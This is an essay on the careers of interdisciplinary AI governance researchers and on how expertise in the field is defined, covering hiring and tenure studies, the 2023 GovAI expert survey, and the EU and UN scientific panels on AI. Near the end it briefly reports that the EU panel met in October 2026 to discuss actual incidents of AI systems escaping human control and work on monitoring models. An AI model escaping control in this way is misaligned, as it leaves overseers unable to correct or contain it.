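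Leahey and colleagues found that the same researcher published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary. Lasting differences in ability, such as some researchers being slower writers, therefore can't explain the drop, although something else could have changed in those years, such as a move to a new topic. The delay seems to arise before anyone submits the paper, since turnaround times at two journals had no relation to how interdisciplinary an article was, and teams that had worked together before lost less time.

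Researchers who wrote single-field papers in several different disciplines published more than others. Combining distant fields in one paper slowed researchers down. The hypothetical scholar's law review articles and international relations article therefore might not have slowed her much, but her paper with the computer scientists probably did. Her difficulty at tenure is different, since she may have written plenty but too little in any one field.

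The citations of interdisciplinary papers also varied more, with more great successes and more failures. A few failures hurt an assistant professor with seven publications much more than a professor with a hundred. Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘paying lip service’ to interdisciplinary research* reports a complaint that promotion criteria ignore how much longer such work takes to be published and cited. Because of this delay, some of the credit may come after the tenure vote.

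### Getting the first job

The best evidence on hiring comes from Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*. They studied 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track jobs at 355 American universities. They used the same kind of index and gave each person the median score of the papers they published around the time of the doctorate.

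In the social sciences, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 10.5% lower odds of a job at a university in the top 5% for the subject. That would reduce a 10% chance to about 9%. The reductions were similar in the natural sciences and engineering, but there was no clear effect in mathematics and computing. Zheng and colleagues controlled for the rank of the doctoral university, numbers of papers and citations, and the adviser's record. The disadvantage shrank when they counted more universities as top ones, so it seems to matter most to people who want the most prestigious jobs.

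The disadvantage fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their doctorate. Among those whom top universities hired into a different field, interdisciplinary research made little or no difference. A political scientist who writes partly about computer security may therefore seem an odd candidate to a leading political science department but a suitable one to a policy school. Zheng and colleagues also found that departments tended to hire people whose research was about as interdisciplinary as that of their existing professors, and that professors at top universities were less interdisciplinary than those elsewhere.

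Women's doctoral research was more interdisciplinary than men's, with an average score of 0.45 compared with 0.41. Women in the social sciences were less likely than men to get jobs at top universities, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once Zheng and colleagues accounted for interdisciplinarity and the other differences between women and men.

In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore measured how often departments hire people whose doctorates are in another field. Among 107,039 tenure-track professors at American universities that award doctorates, 37% had been hired this way. They had waited an average of 1.8 years longer than the others for their first tenure-track job, partly because they held postdoctoral posts more often and for longer.

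Political science departments hired 18% of their professors from other fields, compared with 81% in public policy and 96% in international affairs. These percentages exaggerate how much the fields differ in openness to outsiders, because small fields tend to hire more from outside. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore also found that 77.5% of the professors who changed fields published on topics typical of the same field before and after the move, either the one they had trained in or the one that hired them. A political scientist hired by a public policy department may therefore continue to do ordinary political science.

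Both studies leave out people who never got a tenure-track job, which could distort the results in either direction. If departments hold interdisciplinary candidates to a higher standard, those they hire will be unusually good and the data will understate the disadvantage. This might explain why Zheng and colleagues found that recruits who were more interdisciplinary later published more than their peers, while Leahey and colleagues found that interdisciplinary work reduced output. But some interdisciplinary researchers may not want jobs at the most prestigious departments, in which case part of the apparent disadvantage reflects their own choice.

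### Tenure, grants and leaving research

Few studies examine tenure itself. *How Interdisciplinary Research Affects Tenure Decision at Elite Economics Departments*, a preprint, used the CVs of 553 tenure-track economists at 50 leading North American universities between 2000 and 2024. It matched economists with otherwise similar records and found that interdisciplinary research had no significant effect on whether they got tenure. Articles in five leading journals raised the odds, as *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* also found in a study of the top 35 American departments. Economists who publish in those journals can apparently also work with psychologists or engineers without hurting their chances of tenure.

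This is encouraging, but a sample of 553 could easily miss a moderate effect. These economists had also already won jobs at leading departments, so any disadvantage at hiring would have kept some people out of the sample. Each extra year between an economist's first degree and doctorate was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of tenure, a minor result in the study but a more important one for AI governance. If political science departments behave similarly, a candidate who took a three-year law degree before her doctorate might be less likely to get tenure, although the study can't show whether the delay itself was the cause.

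*Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order* (Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland, 2025) draws on 59 interviews at a prestigious private university. It describes how department members justified keeping interdisciplinary work out of the years before tenure, though some people argued for broader standards. The study covers only one university and does not measure how many people lost their jobs because of this norm.

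The results on peer review depend on how researchers measure interdisciplinarity. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) examined 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals of a physics publisher, including rejected papers, which researchers rarely get to see. When a paper's references were one standard deviation more interdisciplinary, its chance of acceptance was 0.9 percentage points higher. When its title and abstract were more interdisciplinary by the same amount, its chance was 1.2 points lower. Papers with interdisciplinary titles and abstracts were no less likely to be accepted if their references were equally broad. These differences are small, and a paper's quality would easily outweigh them.

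Interdisciplinary grant applicants seem to face a clearer disadvantage. Xiang and colleagues report that Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (*Nature*, 2016) found lower success rates for interdisciplinary proposals, with interdisciplinarity measured from the disciplines that applicants named. Seeber and co-authors later found a smaller disadvantage where no disciplinary panel judged the proposals. However, applicants choose what to propose, and a proposal that combines several fields may be harder to write well.

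Kniffin and Hanks studied graduates' earnings in 2017. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore summarise the American evidence as showing that people with interdisciplinary dissertations earn less in the first year after the doctorate. First-year salary is a poor guide to a career, because a postdoctoral fellow usually earns less than a classmate who joins a company but may still get the job she wanted.

The most alarming figures come from biomedicine. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who earned doctorates between 1970 and 2013, and measured how interdisciplinary they were by the fields of the work they cited. Half of the 1% who were most interdisciplinary at the start of their careers had stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop.

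The comparison involves an extreme group, and people who stop publishing have not necessarily failed. An article about the research, on the website of the radio station AM 590 The Answer, says that many who leave do important work in industry and elsewhere. Among the researchers who stayed, those who began as interdisciplinary became less so, while those who began in one discipline broadened their work later. Dafoe had planned to take the second path, putting off work on AI until he had tenure.

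Interdisciplinary researchers do not always attribute their career difficulties to working across disciplines. In surveys for a 2004 National Research Council report, tenure and promotion were the top obstacle to interdisciplinary work, according to the Association for Interdisciplinary Studies (2023). But *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK* reports that lack of recognition for interdisciplinary work was among the least common problems for the early-career scientists surveyed. Half of them had experienced heavy workloads and a shortage of jobs, and 45% mentioned short contracts. A researcher on a one-year contract at an AI governance centre might report the same problems, and she would have most of them even if every department recognised her interdisciplinary work.

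### Do the results apply to AI governance?

None of these studies examines AI governance researchers as a group. For those in political science departments, the two hiring studies are the most relevant, because both include social scientists and cover the whole country. The results from physics journals and biomedicine are weaker evidence. A biomedical researcher who fails to win grants may have no laboratory, but a political scientist often doesn't need a laboratory to write her next article.

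It is harder to tell whether working across disciplines slows legal scholars' careers. The 116 fields that Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore used do not include law, and Zheng and colleagues studied only people with PhDs, which many law professors lack. Legal scholars often write alone, so they would avoid some of the coordination problems of large teams, but learning a second subject would still take time. The student editors of law reviews have no rival discipline to defend, and leading law schools favor candidates with doctorates, which suggests that training in a second subject does little harm there.

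The disadvantage is also smaller in fields where people are used to interdisciplinary work. Leahey and colleagues found almost no loss of output in the most interdisciplinary fields, such as the life sciences, and a larger loss in fields such as electrical engineering. If the same holds outside the sciences, an AI governance scholar would lose less at a policy school than in a political science department, and the loss would shrink as more of her colleagues took up the subject.

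A direct study would need to include everyone who finished a doctorate or law teaching fellowship on AI governance in certain years, even those who then left for companies, government or research centres, and compare them with people from the same programmes who chose other subjects. Researchers would also have to ask those who left why they did so, because AI companies can hire away people whom universities wanted to keep.

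### Jacobs's defence of disciplines

The sociologist Jerry Jacobs argues in *In Defense of Disciplines* (2014) that critics have misunderstood disciplines. He says disciplines are already open to outside ideas and maintain standards and job markets, and that the interdisciplinary fields meant to replace them also end up dividing.

Ideas and people move between disciplines without anyone reorganising a university. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms inspections, for example, uses game theory, which mathematicians and economists developed. In Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data, even economics, which has a reputation for being closed, hired 22% of its professors from other fields. On this view, a political scientist who needs to understand chips can learn from an engineer and remain a political scientist.

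Disciplines also give readers a way to tell good work from bad. A statistician can see that a comparison between states is unsound, and a lawyer can see that an author has misread a treaty. A committee of people from six backgrounds may have nobody qualified to check a paper's central claim, and may judge the paper by its author's reputation instead.

For a young researcher, Jacobs's best argument for disciplines is perhaps the job market. Hundreds of departments know roughly what someone with a doctorate in political science can teach, even if they have never heard of her adviser. A doctorate in AI governance would mean something to only a few centres, and if one of them closed, as the Future of Humanity Institute did, its graduates would have few places to go. A discipline therefore protects people when a single employer fails or interest in a single subject fades.

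Jacobs's last argument is that when a new field succeeds, it founds journals, trains students and sets its own standards, and its members begin to specialise. Scholars of AI governance could in time divide into experts on chips, liability and treaties who rarely read each other's work. A university that replaced its departments with units for AI, climate and health might then have as many divisions as before, and would need a new unit whenever an important problem appeared.

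These are good reasons to keep political science departments and law schools, but they do not show that either judges unusual work fairly. A department can borrow a theory from economics and still refuse tenure to someone who publishes in economics journals. It also has to judge some claims that its standards don't cover. No political scientist can tell from training alone whether a data centre's electricity use reveals what it is computing, so the department has to trust an engineer or ignore the paper. The job market also protects people who look like members of the discipline, and the hypothetical scholar may not look like one.

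### Joint appointments and cluster hiring

Universities have two common ways to support researchers who work across disciplines. In a joint appointment, one person belongs to two departments. In cluster hiring, a university creates several posts on one theme and spreads them across departments. Bowdoin's ten AI posts in different disciplines are close to this model.

One can argue for a cluster while accepting much of what Jacobs says. Each recruit has colleagues in her home discipline who can test her methods and vouch for her elsewhere. She also has colleagues across the campus who understand her subject, can help teach it and can suggest suitable letter writers. If a university hired a lawyer, a political scientist and a computer scientist to work on AI inspections, each could publish mainly in their own field, and together they could cover a problem that would otherwise require one person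 to satisfy three sets of judges. A cluster also makes the subject less dependent on one professor, who might leave.

There is little evidence that cluster hiring or joint appointments work. Leahey and colleagues cite research on Stanford by Biancani and co-authors, who found that professors published less after taking a joint appointment. The research measured publications rather than promotion, and the professors may have gained something else from the second department. But the finding fits a warning in Miami University's *Advancing the Success of Interdisciplinary Tenure-Track Faculty* that each department may not recognise how much committee work and other service the other requires. Zheng and colleagues list both arrangements among the measures that still need research. A useful test of cluster hiring would compare the tenure rates of cluster hires with those of others who joined the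 same departments in the same years.

There is better evidence that the choice of judges matters. Xiang and colleagues found no penalty for either kind of interdisciplinarity at journals the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, and Seeber's result on grants points the same way. Authors and applicants chose where to send their work, so differences among them may explain part of the result. Still, both results suggest that a university would help an AI governance scholar more by changing who sits on her tenure committee than by adding a second department to her title.

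The terms of the appointment matter for the same reason. Ohio State University's *Tips for Creating an Interdisciplinary or Transdisciplinary Dossier* advises candidates to point to anything their letter of offer says about interdisciplinary work, but some letters may not mention it. The invented scholar would have been safer if her letter had named the department that would vote on her tenure and said whether a paper with computer scientists counted as much as a law review article. A guarantee of at least two evaluation letters from people who study AI governance would also have helped, although the university could not have controlled what they wrote.

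## Who counts as an AI governance specialist

No common degree, journal or examination identifies AI governance specialists, so universities, governments and survey researchers each set their own criteria. For example, a university that promises a candidate evaluation letters from people who study AI governance has to decide who qualifies.

### Four grounds for the title

Someone may claim to be a specialist based on her academic training, technical knowledge, experience in government or industry, or reputation in the field. A law degree or a doctorate in political science shows that she can do research that lawyers or political scientists accept, but not that she knows how developers test a model. A computer scientist may know a lot about testing models but not know which tests a regulator could lawfully demand. Policy schools hire former officials as professors of practice because they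 know how a ministry makes decisions, but a former official may know only one ministry as it was some years ago.

Other specialists can recognise good work of any of these kinds, including work that no department knows how to judge. But they mostly recognise people they have met or read, so they can easily overlook a newcomer or someone who publishes in another language.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two abilities that these grounds tend to mix up. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a specialty. People with interactional expertise cannot do the work, but they can discuss it like insiders because they have spent so long among those who do it. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, tested his own interactional expertise in an experiment reported in 2006. He and a physicist answered the same questions about the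 subject, and nine other physicists tried to tell from the answers which of them was the physicist. Seven could not decide and two chose Collins.

A lawyer who drafts rules for inspecting data centres needs contributory expertise in law and enough interactional expertise in computing to notice when an engineer's answer leaves a loophole. If most AI governance specialists are like her, their common skill is talking to one another, since each contributes to a different discipline. This skill is hard to judge from a CV. It also fades, because people acquire it through long contact with practitioners, according to Collins and Evans, and practitioners' knowledge of AI keeps changing.

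### The 2023 survey

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. All seven authors worked at GovAI. They selected types of employer, then organisations, then people within those organisations, and added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and roles at relevant organisations. They invited 92 people and received 51 replies.

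The survey recorded where people worked but not their disciplines. The analysis compared groups of 25 people from AI companies, 13 from universities and 13 from nonprofits and think tanks. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11, including Dafoe, gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. At least two of the 33, Gillian Hadfield and Noah Feldman, were law professors.

On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 listed practices. For example, 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it and pay outsiders to audit it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew. They worried less about the small sample because they thought the 92 included a large share of the leading experts in a small field, but that depends on their own view of who the leading experts were.

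The large number of company employees probably did not distort the averages much. When asked whether companies should notify a government before releasing a powerful model, company staff averaged 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, academics 1.5 and people from civil society 1.0. The overall average was 0.9, and giving the three groups equal weight would raise it only to 1.0.

The people who were never invited to the survey are a bigger concern. About a quarter of those who answered a question on enterprise risk management, a standard way for large organisations to handle their risks together, chose "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspected that many had not heard of the frameworks given as examples. An airline's risk manager would have known them but, without publications on AI, would not have been invited. The researchers suggested that later surveys include safety engineers, people from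 aviation and nuclear power, and more junior researchers.

The survey is now mainly useful as a record of what a well-connected group thought before the European Union had binding rules for general-purpose AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues instead surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Anyone can check whether a person meets that criterion, and it does not depend on whom the organisers know. But it includes engineers who have never thought about regulation and excludes almost every lawyer and political scientist, so the survey is better suited to questions about technical progress than about what the law should require.

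### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union chose the experts on the AI Act's scientific panel by open application. The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model's risks. If a third of the panel agrees, a member in charge of a task can also ask the office to demand information from a developer, so the choice of experts can affect what a company has to disclose.

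The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 people, each with a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience. They also needed a proven scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Most of the areas are technical, such as cyberattacks, the security of developers' systems and the measurement of computing power. Law is not one of the eight, although two of them include assessing threats to fundamental rights. The regulation's main criterion for expertise mentioned fundamental rights and equality, but the Commission omitted them from that criterion in the call.

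This test would suit the hypothetical tenure candidate with seven publications. Her paper on data centres' electricity use might be her best qualification, because one of the eight areas includes ways to verify developers' claims about the computing power they use.

The panel excludes anyone who works for a provider of AI systems or has a contract with one. This prevents obvious conflicts of interest, but it also keeps out people who know the unreleased models. Dafoe would have to leave Google DeepMind to join. At least 11 others among the 33 named respondents to the 2023 survey would have had to give up the jobs they held then.

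At least four-fifths of members must also be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of those countries can have at most three members, and must have at least one if a suitable person applies. On the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members come from those countries, and seven countries have the maximum of three. Because of this limit, a fourth German would have lost to a less accomplished candidate from another country. Applicants could also submit a statement from a national authority about their expertise. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, urged the Commission not to trust governments' recommendations blindly. He wanted it to choose people for their knowledge of the subject and to include younger experts.

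The Commission's list gives nationalities but not disciplines, so a minimum count can include only members whose academic field is well known. They are counted under law, politics or policy if their doctorate or academic post is in one of those subjects. At least five qualify: Michèle Finck, Céline Castets-Renard and Maarten Herbosch in law, Roxana Radu in politics, and Miles Brundage in science policy. At least 20 are computer scientists. Both numbers are probably higher in reality. The count also leaves out people such as GovAI's Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2023 survey, who works on policy without holding an academic post in it.

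The technical majority fits what the Commission wanted. Its announcement of the panel, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), described the members' experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. Legal scholars can also contribute through a separate Advisory Forum. The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) reported that Finck had joined the panel and the institute had joined the forum. But only the panel can issue formal alerts, and its members will sometimes have to judge whether a company's governance procedures work, in addition to its software.

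### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a 40-member panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The terms required outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes, but no particular degree. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The call for candidates invited specialists in ethics and governance as well as machine learning, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

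More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN's digital technology office, its education and science agency UNESCO, and the International Telecommunication Union reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General then proposed 19 women and 21 men, so about one in 65 applicants succeeded.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* includes a short biography of each member, though the biographies often omit the member's training. Classifying each person by the main field in their biography gives 32 members in computing (including AI research, data science and building computer systems), one in law, politics or policy, and seven in other fields. The seven are two physicists, a philosopher, a journalist, a physician, an economist and a scholar of children's rights online.

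The one member in law, politics or policy is Andrei Neznamov, who leads research on AI governance at a Russian institute and is also a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. The number in computing could reasonably be anything from 29 to 33, because three of the 32 members counted there have biographies with little information about their field, and the economist now leads the development of a language model. A generous count of policy specialists would add Maximilian Nickel, who studies the democratic governance of frontier AI at Meta, and three members with links to policy schools, bringing the total to only five of 40.

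A panel like this is well placed to judge claims about a model's abilities, but few of its members could say why governments might refuse inspections or whether a regulator has the legal power to act. The panel's rules make this less serious by allowing it to consult outside experts and barring it from prescribing policy. Still, describing the impacts of AI requires knowledge of the institutions that use it, and the members will have to recognise when they need outside help.

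Unlike the European panel, this one admits people who work for AI companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, if they disclose their interests. This gives it some of the inside knowledge that the European panel loses by excluding them, but readers have to trust members to assess their employers' products fairly.

Governments argued about the selection when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported that an American representative also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The published criteria partly support this complaint, since they do not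 specify how reviewers should weigh expertise against geography. But the United States objected to the UN's involvement in principle, so a more open procedure would probably not have changed its vote. Ukraine, which abstained, supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee because of his links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The two panels and the named respondents to the 2023 survey are almost entirely different people. Their combined list has 133 names, and only two people appear on it twice. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sits on both panels and co-chairs the UN's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge answered the survey and chairs the European panel. Limits on nationality and employment explain part of the small overlap, and some of the survey's 18 anonymous respondents may also be on the panels.

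### A certificate by examination

Since 2024, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on data protection, has certified people as Artificial Intelligence Governance Professionals. Certification depends on a multiple-choice exam rather than a committee's opinion of the candidate. The exam covers how AI works, the main laws and standards, and how an organisation should manage the systems it develops or uses. Candidates need no particular degree or job, and those who pass must continue their training to keep the certificate.

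This test is open to a compliance officer who taught herself about AI and knows nobody at GovAI or Cambridge. It mainly excludes people who cannot afford it or have no use for it, such as professors whose universities would give them no credit for passing. Employers may overestimate what a pass proves, because a multiple-choice exam can check whether someone knows what the AI Act requires of a developer, but not whether she can find the flaw in that developer's safety tests. Neither panel's published criteria asked for a certificate of this kind.

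### Do a few funders decide who is heard?

The most public dispute about expertise in AI governance concerns fellows in the US Congress. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from existing harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. Some also thought strict licensing of advanced AI would benefit the leading companies, to which Open Philanthropy had ties. Horizon replied that it did not pursue a policy agenda through its fellows, and Open Philanthropy stressed its separation from them.

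Both sides may be right about the facts. A funder does not need to instruct anyone if it pays for a programme that selects people who already share its concerns. LawAI's guarantees to its fellows do not rule out this kind of selection. But a member of Congress can turn a fellow down, ignore her advice or ask somebody else. The reporting is good evidence of who paid, but weak evidence that the fellows changed any law. A researcher could measure the fellows' effect by comparing the bills and hearings of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that applied for one and did not get one.

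The 2023 survey also gives the critics some support. GovAI staff chose the experts, Open Philanthropy has funded GovAI, and two of the 33 named respondents worked for Open Philanthropy. A politician who read that 98% of leading experts supported a practice would not have known how closely some of them were connected.

The European panel is a less clear case. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the panel's 60 members work or have worked at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Three are there now, including the chair, and the UN's limit of two members per affiliation might have kept one of them out. But people from the same centre can disagree. The Commission was looking for specialists in evaluating AI models, and a centre that works on the subject would naturally supply several.

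The UN panel shows little sign of the same network, and none of the survey's named respondents sit on it. The claim that a few funders decide who is heard therefore seems more plausible for Washington and the 2023 survey than for AI governance as a whole.

Disclosure helps outsiders judge such claims. Applicants to the European panel had to declare any support that they or their research institution had received in the previous five years from organisations, including nonprofits, with an interest in the panel's work. A contract with an AI provider disqualifies an applicant, while a philanthropic grant only has to be declared. The Commission publishes the members' declarations. The UN resolution also requires members to disclose their interests, but does not require the disclosures to be published.

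A stricter rule that also excluded people with philanthropic funding would make many researchers at independent centres ineligible, along with the company employees. The panel would then depend mainly on professors with university salaries, whom departments chose by standards that often suit AI governance poorly.

### Would a formal credential help?

A credential would be most useful to employers who need someone for routine compliance work and cannot judge the candidates themselves. It could also make personal connections matter less, since an examiner can mark a stranger's answers the same way as a friend's. Someone far from London and Washington could show what she knows without a reference from a well-known researcher.

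A qualification for AI governance researchers would be hard to design because its syllabus writers would have to decide whether a specialist must know about arms inspections, discrimination in welfare systems or chip security, and few people know all three. A broad syllabus would reward shallow knowledge of everything, while a narrow one would favour the writers' own discipline, just as tenure committees favour theirs.

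The facts also change too quickly for an exam taken every few years. In June 2025 the Commission's call listed loss of control over AI systems and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better ones, among the risks applicants might know about. In October 2026 it convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss actual incidents of loss of control and technical developments in recursive self-improvement and in people's ability to monitor models. Someone who passed an exam in the summer of 2025 might have been able to define both terms, but could not have known about later incidents. Continuing education would help if the courses changed as fast as the technology.

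A practical test would go out of date more slowly. Examiners could give a candidate the safety report for a newly released model and a day to read it, then ask which of the developer's conclusions the report's tests do not support and what a regulator could lawfully demand next. A computer scientist and a lawyer could question her together, much as the physicists questioned Collins. This would show whether she can follow both specialists, which a list of publications or a multiple-choice exam hardly does. It would cost far more per candidate, and somebody would still have to choose the examiners. Choosing them from several disciplines, and from institutions with different funders, would make them less likely to favour the same kind of person.
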